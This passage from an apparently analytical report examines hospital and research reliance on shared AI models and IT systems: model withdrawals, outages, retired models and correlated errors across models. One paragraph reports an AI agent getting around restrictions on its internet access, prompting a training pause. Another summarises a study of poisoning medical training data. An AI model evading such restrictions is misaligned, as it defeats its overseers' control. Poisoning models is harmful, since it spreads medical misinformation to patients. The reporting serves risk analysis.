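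The suspension probably did not seriously harm patients, because Fable 5 had been on sale for little more than three days. That is enough time to start a pilot but hardly enough to test a clinical tool, train staff and stop using the old method. Hospitals could also still use Opus 4.8. Legion is a better-documented case, but it is a legal technology company, and its account of daily damage to its business comes from its own complaint. The suspension is good evidence that a government can remove a leading model worldwide in an evening, but weak evidence of what would happen if the model had been in use for two years.

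### Elsa and the federal ban on Claude

The FDA had been using its AI assistant for much longer when it lost the underlying model. The agency launched Elsa in June 2025 to help staff analyse applications for new drugs and devices, find gaps in the data and decide what to look at first. The consulting firm Deloitte built Elsa around Anthropic's Claude.

The dispute that led to Claude's removal was between Anthropic and the Pentagon and did not concern drug reviews. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude without Anthropic's restrictions, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products, with six months to phase them out. The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, also labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

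The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the FDA, moved much faster than the six months required. One of its AI officials warned staff the same Friday that they would soon lose Claude, according to Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool as Trump seeks full government blacklisting*. On Monday, HHS emailed staff that they could no longer log in and should move their work to another approved tool. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini remained available.

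Elsa kept running, and NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude* reported that staff could still reach Claude through it just after the email. The FDA had also posted a notice on an internal website that Gemini was already available in Elsa and would become its main model. An FDA employee told NOTUS anonymously that there was "no substitute" for Claude in serious scientific work. The employee said the agency had spent a year teaching reviewers to write prompts for Claude, and that the decision would "wipe out 18 months of efforts".

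### What has to be redone when a model is replaced

Elsa uses retrieval-augmented generation. When a reviewer asks a question, the software searches the FDA's documents for relevant passages and gives them to the language model with instructions to answer from them. In *FDA's Elsa AI Switches From Claude To Gemini* (2026) and *Elsa's AI Model Migration* (2026), Chew and Yang argue that the agency had to re-engineer and revalidate this whole system. Chew and Yang, who advise companies that deal with the FDA, inferred this from Elsa's design because the agency has published little about how it made the change. Their list of what can go wrong is still a useful guide to the work involved.

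Customers first have to find every place where they use the old model. Greenberg Traurig advised Fable 5's customers to check model names, aliases and automatic routing, because a forgotten tool might still be sending requests to the withdrawn model. Some software also switches to a provider's newest model by default, so a customer may depend on a model that nobody in the organization chose.

Next, developers have to run the old prompts on the new model, see what goes wrong, and rewrite them. The long instructions inside a tool like Elsa usually reflect months of trial and error with one model. If Claude tended to leave out minor side effects, for example, somebody may have added a line telling it to list them all. A different model given the same line might list every headache in a trial of ten thousand people.

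Retrieval may need less work than Chew and Yang suggest. The search relies on an embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that the software can find passages close in meaning to the question. The embedding model is usually separate from the model that writes the answer. If it stays the same, developers can keep the document index, though they may have to adjust how many passages they send to the new model and in what format. If the embedding model changes too, they have to process every document again, because numbers from different embedding models are not comparable.

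Validation is likely to take the most expert time, because someone has to give the new model old cases with known answers and check the results. Suppose a hospital tries a new model on 100 past cases and finds no serious errors. If the true rate of such errors were *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. The hospital can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 cases without a serious error. At twenty minutes each, these would take an expert 100 hours, and testing for rare but dangerous errors would take far longer.

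Then the staff have to learn how the new model fails. A reviewer who knew that Claude tended to invent references in one kind of summary has to find out where Gemini does it. The institution also has to check how long the new supplier keeps its data and whether the system must move to another cloud. Chew and Yang add that if the FDA reviews half of an application with one model and half with another, the two may produce conflicting analyses, which a company could use to challenge the decision in court.

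### Eighteen months of work, and a substitute within weeks

The FDA moved Elsa to Gemini, and in May 2026 it launched Elsa 4.0 for all staff. Elsa 4.0 could analyse figures, draw charts and run custom agents, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled*. The FDA also merged more than 40 sources of data on applications into one platform, HALO. In April, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had told Congress that more than 90% of FDA reviewers were using AI tools.

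The anonymous employee may still be right. The employee was worried about the quality of the analysis and about effort already spent, and the launch shows only that the FDA had a working assistant. Nobody has published a comparison of how well Elsa performed the same reviews before and after the change. Kennedy's figure is a count of people using AI tools, so it can't be used to judge whether the tools were as good as Claude.

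But the claim that 18 months of work would vanish was probably too strong. Much of that work does not depend on any one model, including the document store, the security arrangements and the reviewers' habit of checking a summary against its source. The figure is also one employee's rough estimate, and Elsa had been running for only about nine months at the time. Chew and Yang later wrote that Deloitte took 18 months to build Elsa, but NOTUS, which they cite, reported only the employee's remark. Some reviewers had also complained that Elsa invented studies and gave inconsistent answers when it ran on Claude.

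The FDA depended on Claude, but Gemini was already inside Elsa when the order came, so Claude was not a single point of failure. In the FDA's description, quoted by Hogan Lovells, reviewers used to bring data to the AI tool, whereas Elsa now "sits on top of" the agency's data. As more of the review process runs through Elsa, the FDA will have more to test each time it changes the model, so the next change could be harder.

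Anthropic sued over the ban. According to Mishcon de Reya, a federal judge held the Pentagon's directive unenforceable because the measures looked more like a punishment for the company than a response to a real security concern. Anthropic and the government were still fighting separate cases in Washington and California in late June, according to Traders Union's *Legion LegalTech challenges U.S. order that cut Anthropic model access*. A ruling against a ban allows agencies to use a supplier again but does not require them to. The FDA had moved Elsa to Gemini and would have had to repeat much of the same work to move it back.

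### Retired models and studies that nobody can repeat

Providers also routinely withdraw old models, because every model they keep running takes up chips that could serve a newer one. The newer model is an improvement for most customers, but retiring the old one prevents exact replication of scientific results published from it. Other researchers can no longer give the same model the same inputs and check whether they get the same results.

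On Monday 20 March 2023, OpenAI told users of Codex, its model for writing computer code, that it would shut off access that Thursday. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, objected in *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* (2023) that a large body of academic work relied on Codex, and that other researchers would no longer be able to reproduce that work. After the criticism, OpenAI agreed to keep Codex available to researchers who applied through a special programme. This kept much of the work reproducible, but it depended on OpenAI's decision to continue access.

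After a model is withdrawn, researchers can still check a study's scoring and statistics if the original team saved the model's answers. They can also repeat the experiment on a newer model, but if the result differs, they cannot tell whether the first study was mistaken or the two models behave differently. Suppose a 2024 paper reports that a model suggested the right diagnosis in 80% of difficult cases, and a 2026 team gets 65% with its successor. Researchers would need the old model to find out whether the 80% was right.

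A provider can also change a model without changing its name. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tested two versions of GPT-4 in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023). The March 2023 version correctly told prime numbers from composite ones 84% of the time, and the June version only 51%. Providers now offer dated versions that stay fixed, which solves this problem until they retire the version. Anthropic promised in 2025 to keep the parameters of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. This would allow it to bring a model back, but does not give outside researchers a right to use it. A laboratory that needs to repeat its work in ten years would do better to use an open-weight model and save its own copy.

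### Safety pauses and changes of terms

When a developer announces a safety pause, the wording can leave unclear whether the pause affects only its own work or also its customers. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI announced a pause in training, evaluation and tool-using "inference" for its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Inference means running a finished model, which is also what happens when a hospital sends it a question, so OpenAI's wording does not rule out a pause for outside users. However, the pause appears not to have reached them, since the press understood it as a pause in training and no hospital, laboratory or other customer is known to have lost a released model because of it.

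A change of terms can cut off some customers without affecting the rest. The AlphaFold 3 licence shut out companies that wanted to predict protein structures, and a new owner could similarly restrict a service that researchers now use for free. A less obvious example is the condition Anthropic placed on Fable 5 from the day it launched, which required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. Anthropic acknowledged that this change of policy had real drawbacks. A hospital whose rules forbid suppliers to store patients' records could not have used Fable 5 for those records even if the government had never sent its letter.

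## What happens when a shared system goes down

A shared system can also fail without anyone deciding to withdraw it. If a criminal breaks in, a supplier sends out a faulty update or a contractor forgets a task, every customer can lose the service at once. The best measurements of the effects come from ordinary IT failures in payment networks, security software and hospital networks. No AI outage in a hospital or laboratory is known to have been studied as closely.

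Some lessons from these failures also apply to AI, because suppliers, networks and staff mostly determine how long an outage lasts, how many institutions it hits at once and how well their fallbacks work. What the software does matters much less. AI tools also run on the same networks and record systems, so an ordinary failure can stop them too. The harm per hour in these outages is not a guide to the harm from losing an AI tool, because losing patients' records is a different problem from losing a model that reads them.

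### How availability multiplies along a chain

A service that needs several components works only when all of them work. Suppose an AI scribe needs the hospital's network, a login service, the record system, a cloud and a foundation model. Each works 99.9% of the time, which means it is down for just under nine hours a year, and each fails independently of the others. The share of the time that all five work is the product of the five:

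0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.995

The scribe therefore works about 99.5% of the time and is down for about 44 hours a year, even though every supplier delivers the 99.9% uptime it promised. If some components tend to fail together, total downtime is lower because their outages overlap. But a fault that disables several components at once will probably stop other tools as well.

An average of 44 hours of downtime a year could mean seven minutes a day, which staff would hardly notice, or a single failure of over 18 days in ten years. To see why the second is worse, take the imagined hospital that uses a drafting tool to report more scans than its radiologists could otherwise manage. Suppose 100 scans arrive each day, and the radiologists can report 60 a day without the tool and 110 with it. During an outage the backlog grows by 40 scans a day, and afterwards it shrinks by only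 10 a day. A 44-hour outage leaves about 73 scans waiting, which take a week to clear. An 18-day outage leaves more than 730, which take over ten weeks.

The total time that scans spend waiting grows with the square of the outage's length, because a longer outage produces a longer queue that also takes longer to clear. Over a decade, one 18-day failure causes ten times as much waiting as a 44-hour failure every year, though average availability is the same. This calculation assumes that the radiologists can keep up 60 scans a day throughout, which overtime may make possible for a weekend but not for three weeks.

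Hospitals that have to use downtime procedures (manual routines for when computers fail) after a successful cyberattack rely on them for an average of more than 24 days, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a journal article about the 2024 CrowdStrike failure. The American Hospital Association tells its members to plan for 30 days or longer without a supplier's technology.

### Change Healthcare

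Change Healthcare, a clearinghouse owned by the insurance group UnitedHealth, passes claims and payments between health-care providers and insurers. It also processes prescriptions, checks patients' insurance and handles prior authorisation, the approval an insurer gives before it will pay for a treatment. It handles 15 billion transactions a year and touches one in three patient records, according to the American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Underscores Urgent Need to Strengthen Cyber Preparedness*. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *What We Learned* puts its share of US medical claims at nearly 40%.

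On 21 February 2024 a Russian ransomware group encrypted much of Change's system, making it unusable. UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told the committee that one server had lacked multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. UnitedHealth had bought Change in late 2022 and was still upgrading its older technology. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), when Change discovered the attack, it disconnected the affected system and took others offline to stop the ransomware from spreading. Part of the outage was therefore Change's own precaution. An AI supplier that found an intruder in its systems might well do the same, cutting customers off from a model the intruder had never touched.

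UnitedHealth paid a ransom of $22 million, but this did not bring the service back quickly. In a letter of 29 April, more than two months after the attack, the American Hospital Association (2024) wrote that significant parts of Change's service were "still being brought back online". In a March survey, 60% of hospitals said they would need between two weeks and three months to get back to normal once Change was fully working again. This was a forecast made while Change was still down, but it is consistent with hospitals having to clear a backlog while new work arrived.

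The American Hospital Association's *AHA Survey* (2024) reports that 74% of the nearly 1,000 hospitals that responded saw a direct effect on patient care. Nearly 40% had patients who struggled to get care because of delays in insurers' procedures, such as prior authorisation. Even more hospitals, 94%, reported financial effects, and a third said the attack had disrupted more than half of their revenue. When it released the results, the American Hospital Association (2024) reported that more than 80% of hospitals had trouble with cash flow, and that nearly 60% of those put the effect on revenue at $1 million a day or more.

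Other clearinghouses existed, but 67% of the hospitals found it difficult or very difficult to switch to one. Most tried workarounds, but 81% called them only somewhat successful and 11% called them unsuccessful. For many hospitals, Change Healthcare was a single point of failure because they could not move to a competitor in time.

The association was pressing the government and UnitedHealth for help when it ran the survey, and badly affected hospitals had more reason to reply. A separate survey by CHIME, whose members are hospital IT leaders, found milder effects on care. *How the Change Healthcare hack affected patient care*, in Becker's Hospital Review, says that 13% of respondents reported no impact, 40% said care was "somewhat" affected, and 20% chose one of the two most serious answers. Most hospitals probably saw some effect on care and a minority saw a severe one, but neither survey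 counted how many patients were harmed.

Much of the damage came from interrupted payments, and an AI outage could interrupt them too. If a hospital relies on an AI coding tool and no longer has enough human coders, it can keep treating patients during an outage but cannot send out bills.

### The CrowdStrike failure

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to millions of Windows computers that ran its Falcon software. The computers crashed, and technicians had to repair each one in person. Mass General Brigham, the largest health system in the Boston area, cancelled every non-urgent operation, procedure and visit that day, according to CBS News' *Microsoft outage forces Mass General Brigham to cancel non-urgent surgeries, hospital visits*.

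When the CrowdStrike update went out, a team at the University of California, San Diego, was already monitoring hospitals' internet-facing systems for signs of ransomware and had two weeks of normal readings. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) used these readings to study 2,232 US hospitals, all users of Epic's health records. Every three hours, their scanner contacted the hospitals' internet addresses and counted how many responded. They recorded a disruption when a hospital's count was at least two standard deviations from its usual level. They also tested the hospitals' FHIR endpoints, the standard connections through which outside software exchanges data with a health record. Four researchers then looked into each failed service to identify its purpose.

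The researchers detected disruptions at 759 hospitals, or 34%, and identified 1,098 services that had failed. Of these, 239 were patient-facing, including imaging systems, fetal monitors and the portals where staff look up records. Another 169 supported hospital operations, such as staff rosters, and 58 supported research, including clinical trial databases and a system for enrolling patients in rare-disease studies. The remaining services, more than half of the total, either had little to do with care, such as a donations page, or could not be identified. About 58% of the disruptions that the researchers timed with the address scans ended within six hours, but about 8% lasted more than 48 hours.

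Some hospitals will stray two standard deviations from normal on any day, so the address scans may include a few false alarms. The FHIR results are clearer. Failures averaged 6 a day in the two weeks before the update and reached 128 on the day itself. These results also matter more for AI, because a scribe or triage tool that relied on one of the failed connections would have had no data to work on, even if the tool and its model were working.

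Tully and colleagues could observe the hospitals only from outside. Staff may have kept a system running internally after its public internet address stopped responding, and internal systems may have failed without any outward sign. The researchers did not measure what happened to patients. The 34% figure cannot be generalized to all US hospitals because they studied only Epic's customers.

A failure that hits many hospitals at once also weakens an important fallback, sending patients elsewhere. When a cybersecurity incident took many of Brockton Hospital's systems offline in April 2026, ambulances went to other hospitals and staff prepared to work on paper for two weeks, according to Boston 25 News' *Brockton Hospital still dealing with aftermath of cybersecurity incident*. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* cites evidence that emergency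 departments near an attacked hospital become crowded. If a neighbouring hospital uses the same supplier, it may be working on paper as well.

ECRI, a non-profit patient safety organisation, uses the term "digital darkness" for a sudden, widespread loss of electronic systems and patient information. ECRI (2026) ranked hospitals' unpreparedness for such an event second among health technology hazards for 2026, behind the misuse of AI chatbots. ECRI's *When Healthcare Systems Go Dark* gives two reasons for the growing danger that apply directly to AI tools: hospitals link their systems more closely and rely more on outside vendors. The ranking is based on expert judgement informed by incident reports and device tests, so it does not estimate how often such events occur.

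### The outages of late 2026

Around noon on 8 October 2026, computers went down at more than 12 Mass General Brigham hospitals. Staff used paper forms, and care continued except for some elective outpatient procedures. One patient ready to move to a recovery centre had to stay because nobody could complete his electronic transfer documents, his wife told WHDH (2026), a Boston television station. Systems began to return that night. The hospital group ruled out a cyberattack but had not yet found the cause.

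Five days later, all three of Singapore's public health-care groups lost services for nine and a half hours. They shared a domain name system (DNS) service, which tells computers where to find an application on the network. A contractor had failed to make a required security update before a scheduled change, according to The Straits Times' *Missed security update led to 9 1⁄2 hours public healthcare service outage*. The outage disrupted appointment bookings, visitor registration, billing and the dispensing of medicines. Hospitals rescheduled about 4,000 outpatient appointments, and some patients waited up to two hours longer.

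The hospitals had two data centres, but both depended on the same DNS service, so switching between them would not have helped. If two data centres each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, both are down at once for about 32 seconds a year. If both also depend on one DNS service that works 99.9% of the time, the hospitals lose access to both for almost nine hours a year.

Clinical care held up fairly well. Clinicians consulted read-only copies of selected patient records, and extra staff and volunteers helped with registration and payment. NHG Health, one of the groups, said surgery, emergency care and scans continued with minimal disruption, according to The Business Times' *Singapore healthcare system outage*. The government reported no harm to patients. Tan Kiat How, a health minister, told Parliament that splitting up the hospitals' IT would not necessarily have prevented the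 failure and could have made it much harder to diagnose and repair. He was defending his own government's system, but his point about diagnosis is plausible because engineers needed time to find the fault even with one agency in charge.

In November several large US organisations, mostly outside health care, had system failures within days of each other. Microsoft's email stopped working, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted flights nationwide, and JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency had outages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’*. The organisations blamed causes including a software bug, an internal update and routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said there had been no cyberattack and that many institutions were patching and upgrading old systems. Officials also played down the idea that AI agents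 were responsible. The transport secretary, Sean Duffy, said the FAA's new AI tool had not contributed to the agency's failure, though four days later he still could not name the root cause.

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia agreed that neither a foreign government nor rogue AI was to blame, but he thought AI had contributed indirectly. He said in WVTF's *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors are* (2026) that organisations used to find a possible security flaw once a week or once a month, whereas AI agents now find hundreds. Teams work around the clock to patch systems that were not designed for such frequent repairs, and some of the systems break. He expected more outages for this reason, although he saw no evidence that AI-related problems had caused the FAA outage.

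Warner's account deserves some weight because he had spoken to security experts at JPMorgan, Apple and the National Security Agency. The organisations' own explanations are compatible with it, but in those reported by the Los Angeles Times, no organisation mentioned a flaw found by AI. Herbert Lin, a cybersecurity researcher at Stanford University, told the newspaper that a common agent behind all the failures seemed very unlikely but that nobody could yet rule it out.

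If Warner is right, AI can cause outages in systems that contain no AI. Hospitals under the same pressure could suffer outages by patching too hastily or too slowly. A security update disabled the computers of CrowdStrike's customers, and hospitals in Singapore lost services because someone had missed a security update.

### When the AI service itself fails

Few outages of clinical and research AI services have been documented. The nearest well-documented cases, the suspension of Fable 5 and the FDA's loss of Claude, were withdrawals rather than outages. Tully and colleagues studied the CrowdStrike failure, but they sorted services by purpose and did not count AI tools separately. They also found cloud services harder to observe from outside, and suppliers run many AI tools in the cloud. They point out that no public surveillance system monitors whether hospitals' critical technology is working.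 An AI scribe could fail for an afternoon in fifty hospitals without any public record of it, so the lack of known cases is poor evidence that these services are reliable.

The effects of an AI outage have to be inferred largely from how hospitals use the tools. When the records system fails, staff lose access to information. A doctor who admits an unconscious patient cannot look up whether the patient is allergic to penicillin. Some information may be lost for good. In New Zealand, a doctor had to rewrite discharge summaries from memory after problems with the electronic record, the Otago Daily Times reported. When only the AI fails, the hospital still has the information but has less capacity to process it. The allergy is still in the record, but it may be on page 212, and staff have to find it without the tool.

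A records outage and an AI outage therefore need different fallbacks. Read-only copies helped Singapore's clinicians because they restored the missing information. They would not help a hospital that has all its records but, without its AI, too few people to read the scans. That hospital needs more staff time, another model or less work. For a few hours, it can usually manage by reporting urgent scans first and postponing routine ones, so a short AI outage is probably less dangerous than a records outage of the same length. That difference shrinks as the backlog grows, and shrinks faster if the hospital has cut its staffing to match the AI's speed.

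Some AI outages produce no backlog. In the Danish colonoscopy trial, the software helped endoscopists find adenomas in about one more patient in every eight without slowing them down. If a clinic that examines 20 patients a day lost the software for two days, it would still see everyone on time. But at that rate, its endoscopists would find no adenoma in about five patients in whom they would have found one, probably small, with the software. The usual measures of an outage's size, such as cancelled appointments and hours of delay, would all be normal.

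In a laboratory, the data usually survive an AI outage too, and most analyses can wait a day. The exceptions are experiments with a deadline, such as the imagined enzyme group's work with perishable cell cultures.

If a failure of the records or the network also takes down the AI, the hospital loses both the information and the help in reading it. Once the records return, staff have to enter everything they wrote on paper, without the AI's help if it comes back later. Ng argues in *Two tech outages in a month are a warning for Singapore's hospitals* that deeper reliance on clinical AI calls for backup systems that go beyond manual fallbacks. Manual work was enough in Singapore during a nine-and-a-half-hour outage that mainly affected bookings, registration, dispensing and billing. It is a much less promising substitute for a model that reads hundreds of scans a day, especially if the outage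 lasts for weeks.

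## How one model's error appears in many places at once

Staff usually notice an outage within minutes, but wrong answers from a shared model are harder to spot because each hospital sees only its own patients. If a hundred hospitals use a model that misreads one rare kind of scan, each may see only one puzzling case a year and put it down to bad luck.

One model's error can appear in many places at once when many institutions making similar decisions use the same model, or models built on the same base. This is called algorithmic monoculture, a term borrowed from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop of genetically similar plants.

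Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that monoculture can do harm even if no such disaster happens. In their mathematical model, two firms take turns, in random order, to hire one person each from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm that the other firm can also use. If both use the algorithm, they get the same ranking, so the second firm has to take the next name on a list whose mistakes have already affected the first choice. Its own evaluator would have ranked the remaining candidates independently. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions on how the rankings behave, there is always some algorithm that is more accurate than the human evaluators and that each firm does best to adopt, even though both would hire better people on average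 if neither used it.

The proof doesn't carry over to diagnosis, because hospitals don't compete for patients in this way. Its setting is closer to two research funders choosing from the same pile of proposals. The loss may also be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss for one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare, but it leaves other models of monoculture for future work.

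In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) focused more on the people being judged. They widened the definition of monoculture to include systems that share components, such as training data or a foundation model, and asked whether the same person then gets a bad result everywhere. In medicine, one hospital's software could miss a patient's tumour, and related software at a second hospital could miss it again.

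One measure of shared failure divides the rate at which all the systems fail the same person by the rate expected if they failed independently. If two hospitals each miss 10% of tumours and their errors are independent, both will miss the same tumour 1% of the time. If both actually miss it 4% of the time, the ratio is 4. In experiments using this measure, sharing training data reliably raised the ratio. Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it. Training only a small final layer on top of the model made failures more uniform than adjusting the whole model did. Two products built on the same foundation model therefore don't necessarily share all of its faults.

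### Better on average, worse in the bad cases

Suppose each of *n* hospitals has a probability *p* of getting a certain kind of case wrong, and *r* is the correlation between the errors of any two hospitals. At *r* = 0 the hospitals err independently, and at *r* = 1 either all of them err or none do. The expected number of hospitals that get the case wrong is *np*, whatever the correlation. But the variance, which measures how far the number strays from that average, is

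*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

Each hospital contributes *p*(1 − *p*) by itself, and each pairing of one hospital with another adds *r* times as much again. The standard deviation is the square root of the total. For 100 hospitals with a 2% chance of error each:

| Correlation between hospitals | Expected failures | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | about 10 |
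| 1 | 2 | 14 |

If errors at 100 hospitals have a correlation of 1, all 100 make the same mistake on one kind of case in 50 and no mistakes on the other 49.

Suppose that without the shared model, the hospitals' own doctors would err independently 3% of the time. The model is better on average, erring 2% of the time. But if all the hospitals relied on the model, more than ten of them would err together on one in 50 kinds of case, compared with about one in 5,000 if they relied on their doctors.

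If every error did the same harm, the model would still be the better choice because it makes fewer errors. But clustered errors can each do more harm. They fall on the same kind of patient every time, and a second opinion from another hospital no longer helps that patient. No hospital has better results than the others, so there is no difference that might lead somebody to investigate. Once somebody finds the fault, 100 hospitals have to recall patients at the same time.

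### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Hospitals could lower the correlation by choosing different models, but only if those models err on different cases. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on two sets of multiple-choice answers, one from 71 language models answering 14,042 questions and the other from 349 models answering 12,032. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

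When two models both answered a question in the first set wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second set, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, against 13%. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more. So did more accurate models, even across different companies and designs. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A hospital that bought products based on these two models would have had no way of knowing how alike they were.

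Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate CVs against job descriptions, then simulated a job market in which each firm interviews its top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms choosing at random, almost everyone would get an interview somewhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. Some of them may have been unsuitable, so this figure doesn't measure error alone.

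Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, dispute how much of this agreement should count as monoculture. Raghavan had worked on the original hiring model and Nikhil Garg on the study of correlated errors, so both were questioning research they had contributed to. They point out that two unrelated students will also do well on easy questions and badly on hard ones. When they adjusted for each question's estimated difficulty, most of the excess correlation between models disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative.

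However, they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions in it look hard, and correcting for difficulty hides the shared error that researchers are looking for. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this by analysing OpenAI's models alone. Those models seemed uncorrelated, but the correlation among them reappeared as other companies' models were added. Jo and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell from their data whether the models share a blind spot or the questions are simply hard. The patient gets a wrong answer everywhere in either case. Returning to human doctors would probably help if the models learned the same mistake from the same text, but it may not if the case is hard for everyone.

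Newer studies mostly agree that different models tend to make similar mistakes, though few of these studies are medical. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. Those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a majority vote did worse than the best single model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading companies' models. It cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but that range comes from another study, so the comparison is rough.

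*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates and found that different models' errors had correlations of 0.37 to 0.60 on four sets of questions. Dividing *n* by the square bracket in the variance formula gives the number of independent models that would be as informative as *n* correlated ones. At a correlation of 0.59, thirty different models are only as informative as 1.65 independent ones. These correlations are for the size of numerical errors, so they can't be used directly in the hospital calculation, but they suggest that 0.5 is not an extreme value.

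*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 2,005 decisions about cancer treatment. For 42.1% of the decisions, none of the models gave a fully correct answer. On the 1,586 questions based on treatment guidelines, the figure was 35.7%. If the models had failed independently at their individual rates, all nine would have failed on about 4.4% of the guideline questions. The ratio of observed to expected joint failures, which Bommasani and colleagues proposed, is therefore about 8. The models did worst when they had to recognise that a patient belonged in a different part of the guideline.

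Many of the models' answers earned partial credit, though usually very little, and only nine guideline questions got a completely wrong answer from every model. The results therefore do not mean that all nine models gave dangerous advice in a third of cases. The models may also have failed in different ways, and some of the overlap must be due to hard questions. Errors in the official answers explain little of the overlap, since two oncologists who checked 80 of the questions that no model got fully right agreed that the official answer was wrong in only two.

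*LiveMedBench* (2026) offers some counter-evidence. It compared different models' lists of their 100 worst medical cases and found an average overlap of 0.24, measured as the cases on both lists divided by the cases on either. It calls this low and attributes the failures to gaps in particular models. But an overlap of 0.24 means that two lists share about 39 cases, while chance alone would produce about ten in a set of 1,000 cases. The models' failures do differ, but much less than they would if the models were independent.

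Even an accurate correlation between pairs of models can understate the risk that all of them fail together. Suppose three models answer four questions. All three get the first question wrong, and each also gets a different one of the remaining questions wrong. Each model is wrong half the time, and any two are both wrong a quarter of the time, as if they were independent. But all three are wrong together a quarter of the time, twice the rate that independence would give. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found a similar gap among 67 models, which all failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems when a standard statistical model fitted to every pair predicted 2.3%. The result rests on only 17 problems and comes from a single author at a company, but the general point is mathematical and doesn't depend on it. The variance formula gives the typical spread of failures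 and can't give the probability of the worst case.

### How one fault reaches many institutions

A developer can build an error into a model by training it to predict the wrong thing. The best-known example predates today's language models. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial algorithm that US hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. By industry estimates, tools of this kind covered about 200 million people a year.

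The algorithm was supposed to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict the cost of their care. Care for Black patients cost less than care for equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to it, so the algorithm gave them lower scores. Among patients with scores high enough for automatic referral to the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the proportion of those patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm predicted costs accurately, so a hospital that compared the predictions with its bills would have found nothing wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues examined one hospital's patients in detail, but any customer using the same cost target risked the same bias.

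False information in the training data can also put the same fault into every product built on a model. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber et al., 2025) reports that replacing 0.001% of a widely used collection of training text with medical misinformation increased harmful content in a model's answers by 4.8%. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, so a hospital could not have used those scores to tell them apart. Alber and colleagues also built a filter that checks a model's answers against a database of established medical relationships, and it caught about 92% of the harmful content. The study used models far smaller than today's leading ones and did not show that anyone had poisoned a model in clinical use. But developers often train on the same public text, so one poisoned source could affect several companies'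 models.

An update can bring a new fault to every customer on the same day, including those who don't know the model has changed. GPT-4's decline in identifying prime numbers in 2023 was an example. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) points out that scientific papers have no convention for recording which model version the researchers used.

Results on Zhang and colleagues' cancer questions suggest how such a change could affect medicine. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave fully correct answers to 15.8% of the guideline questions, compared with 23.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer model failed to stop and ask for needed information 158 times, up from 56, and there were 173 cases in which it chose a treatment before confirming that the patient was eligible, up from 48. Google released these as separate, named versions, so this was not a silent update.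 But a vendor might switch its product from one to the other without telling the hospital, and a doctor used to the older model's caution would have no reason to expect the change.

A model can also become less reliable without any update, because the patients it is used on change. Researchers call this drift, and a shared event can cause it in many hospitals at once. Epic's sepsis model warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection. At 24 US hospitals, the share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21% in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021). Some of these alerts were probably right, since hospitals had postponed routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker. But the University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off in April 2020 because it was producing too many false alerts (Finlayson and colleagues, 2021,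 *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*).

### The narrowing of science

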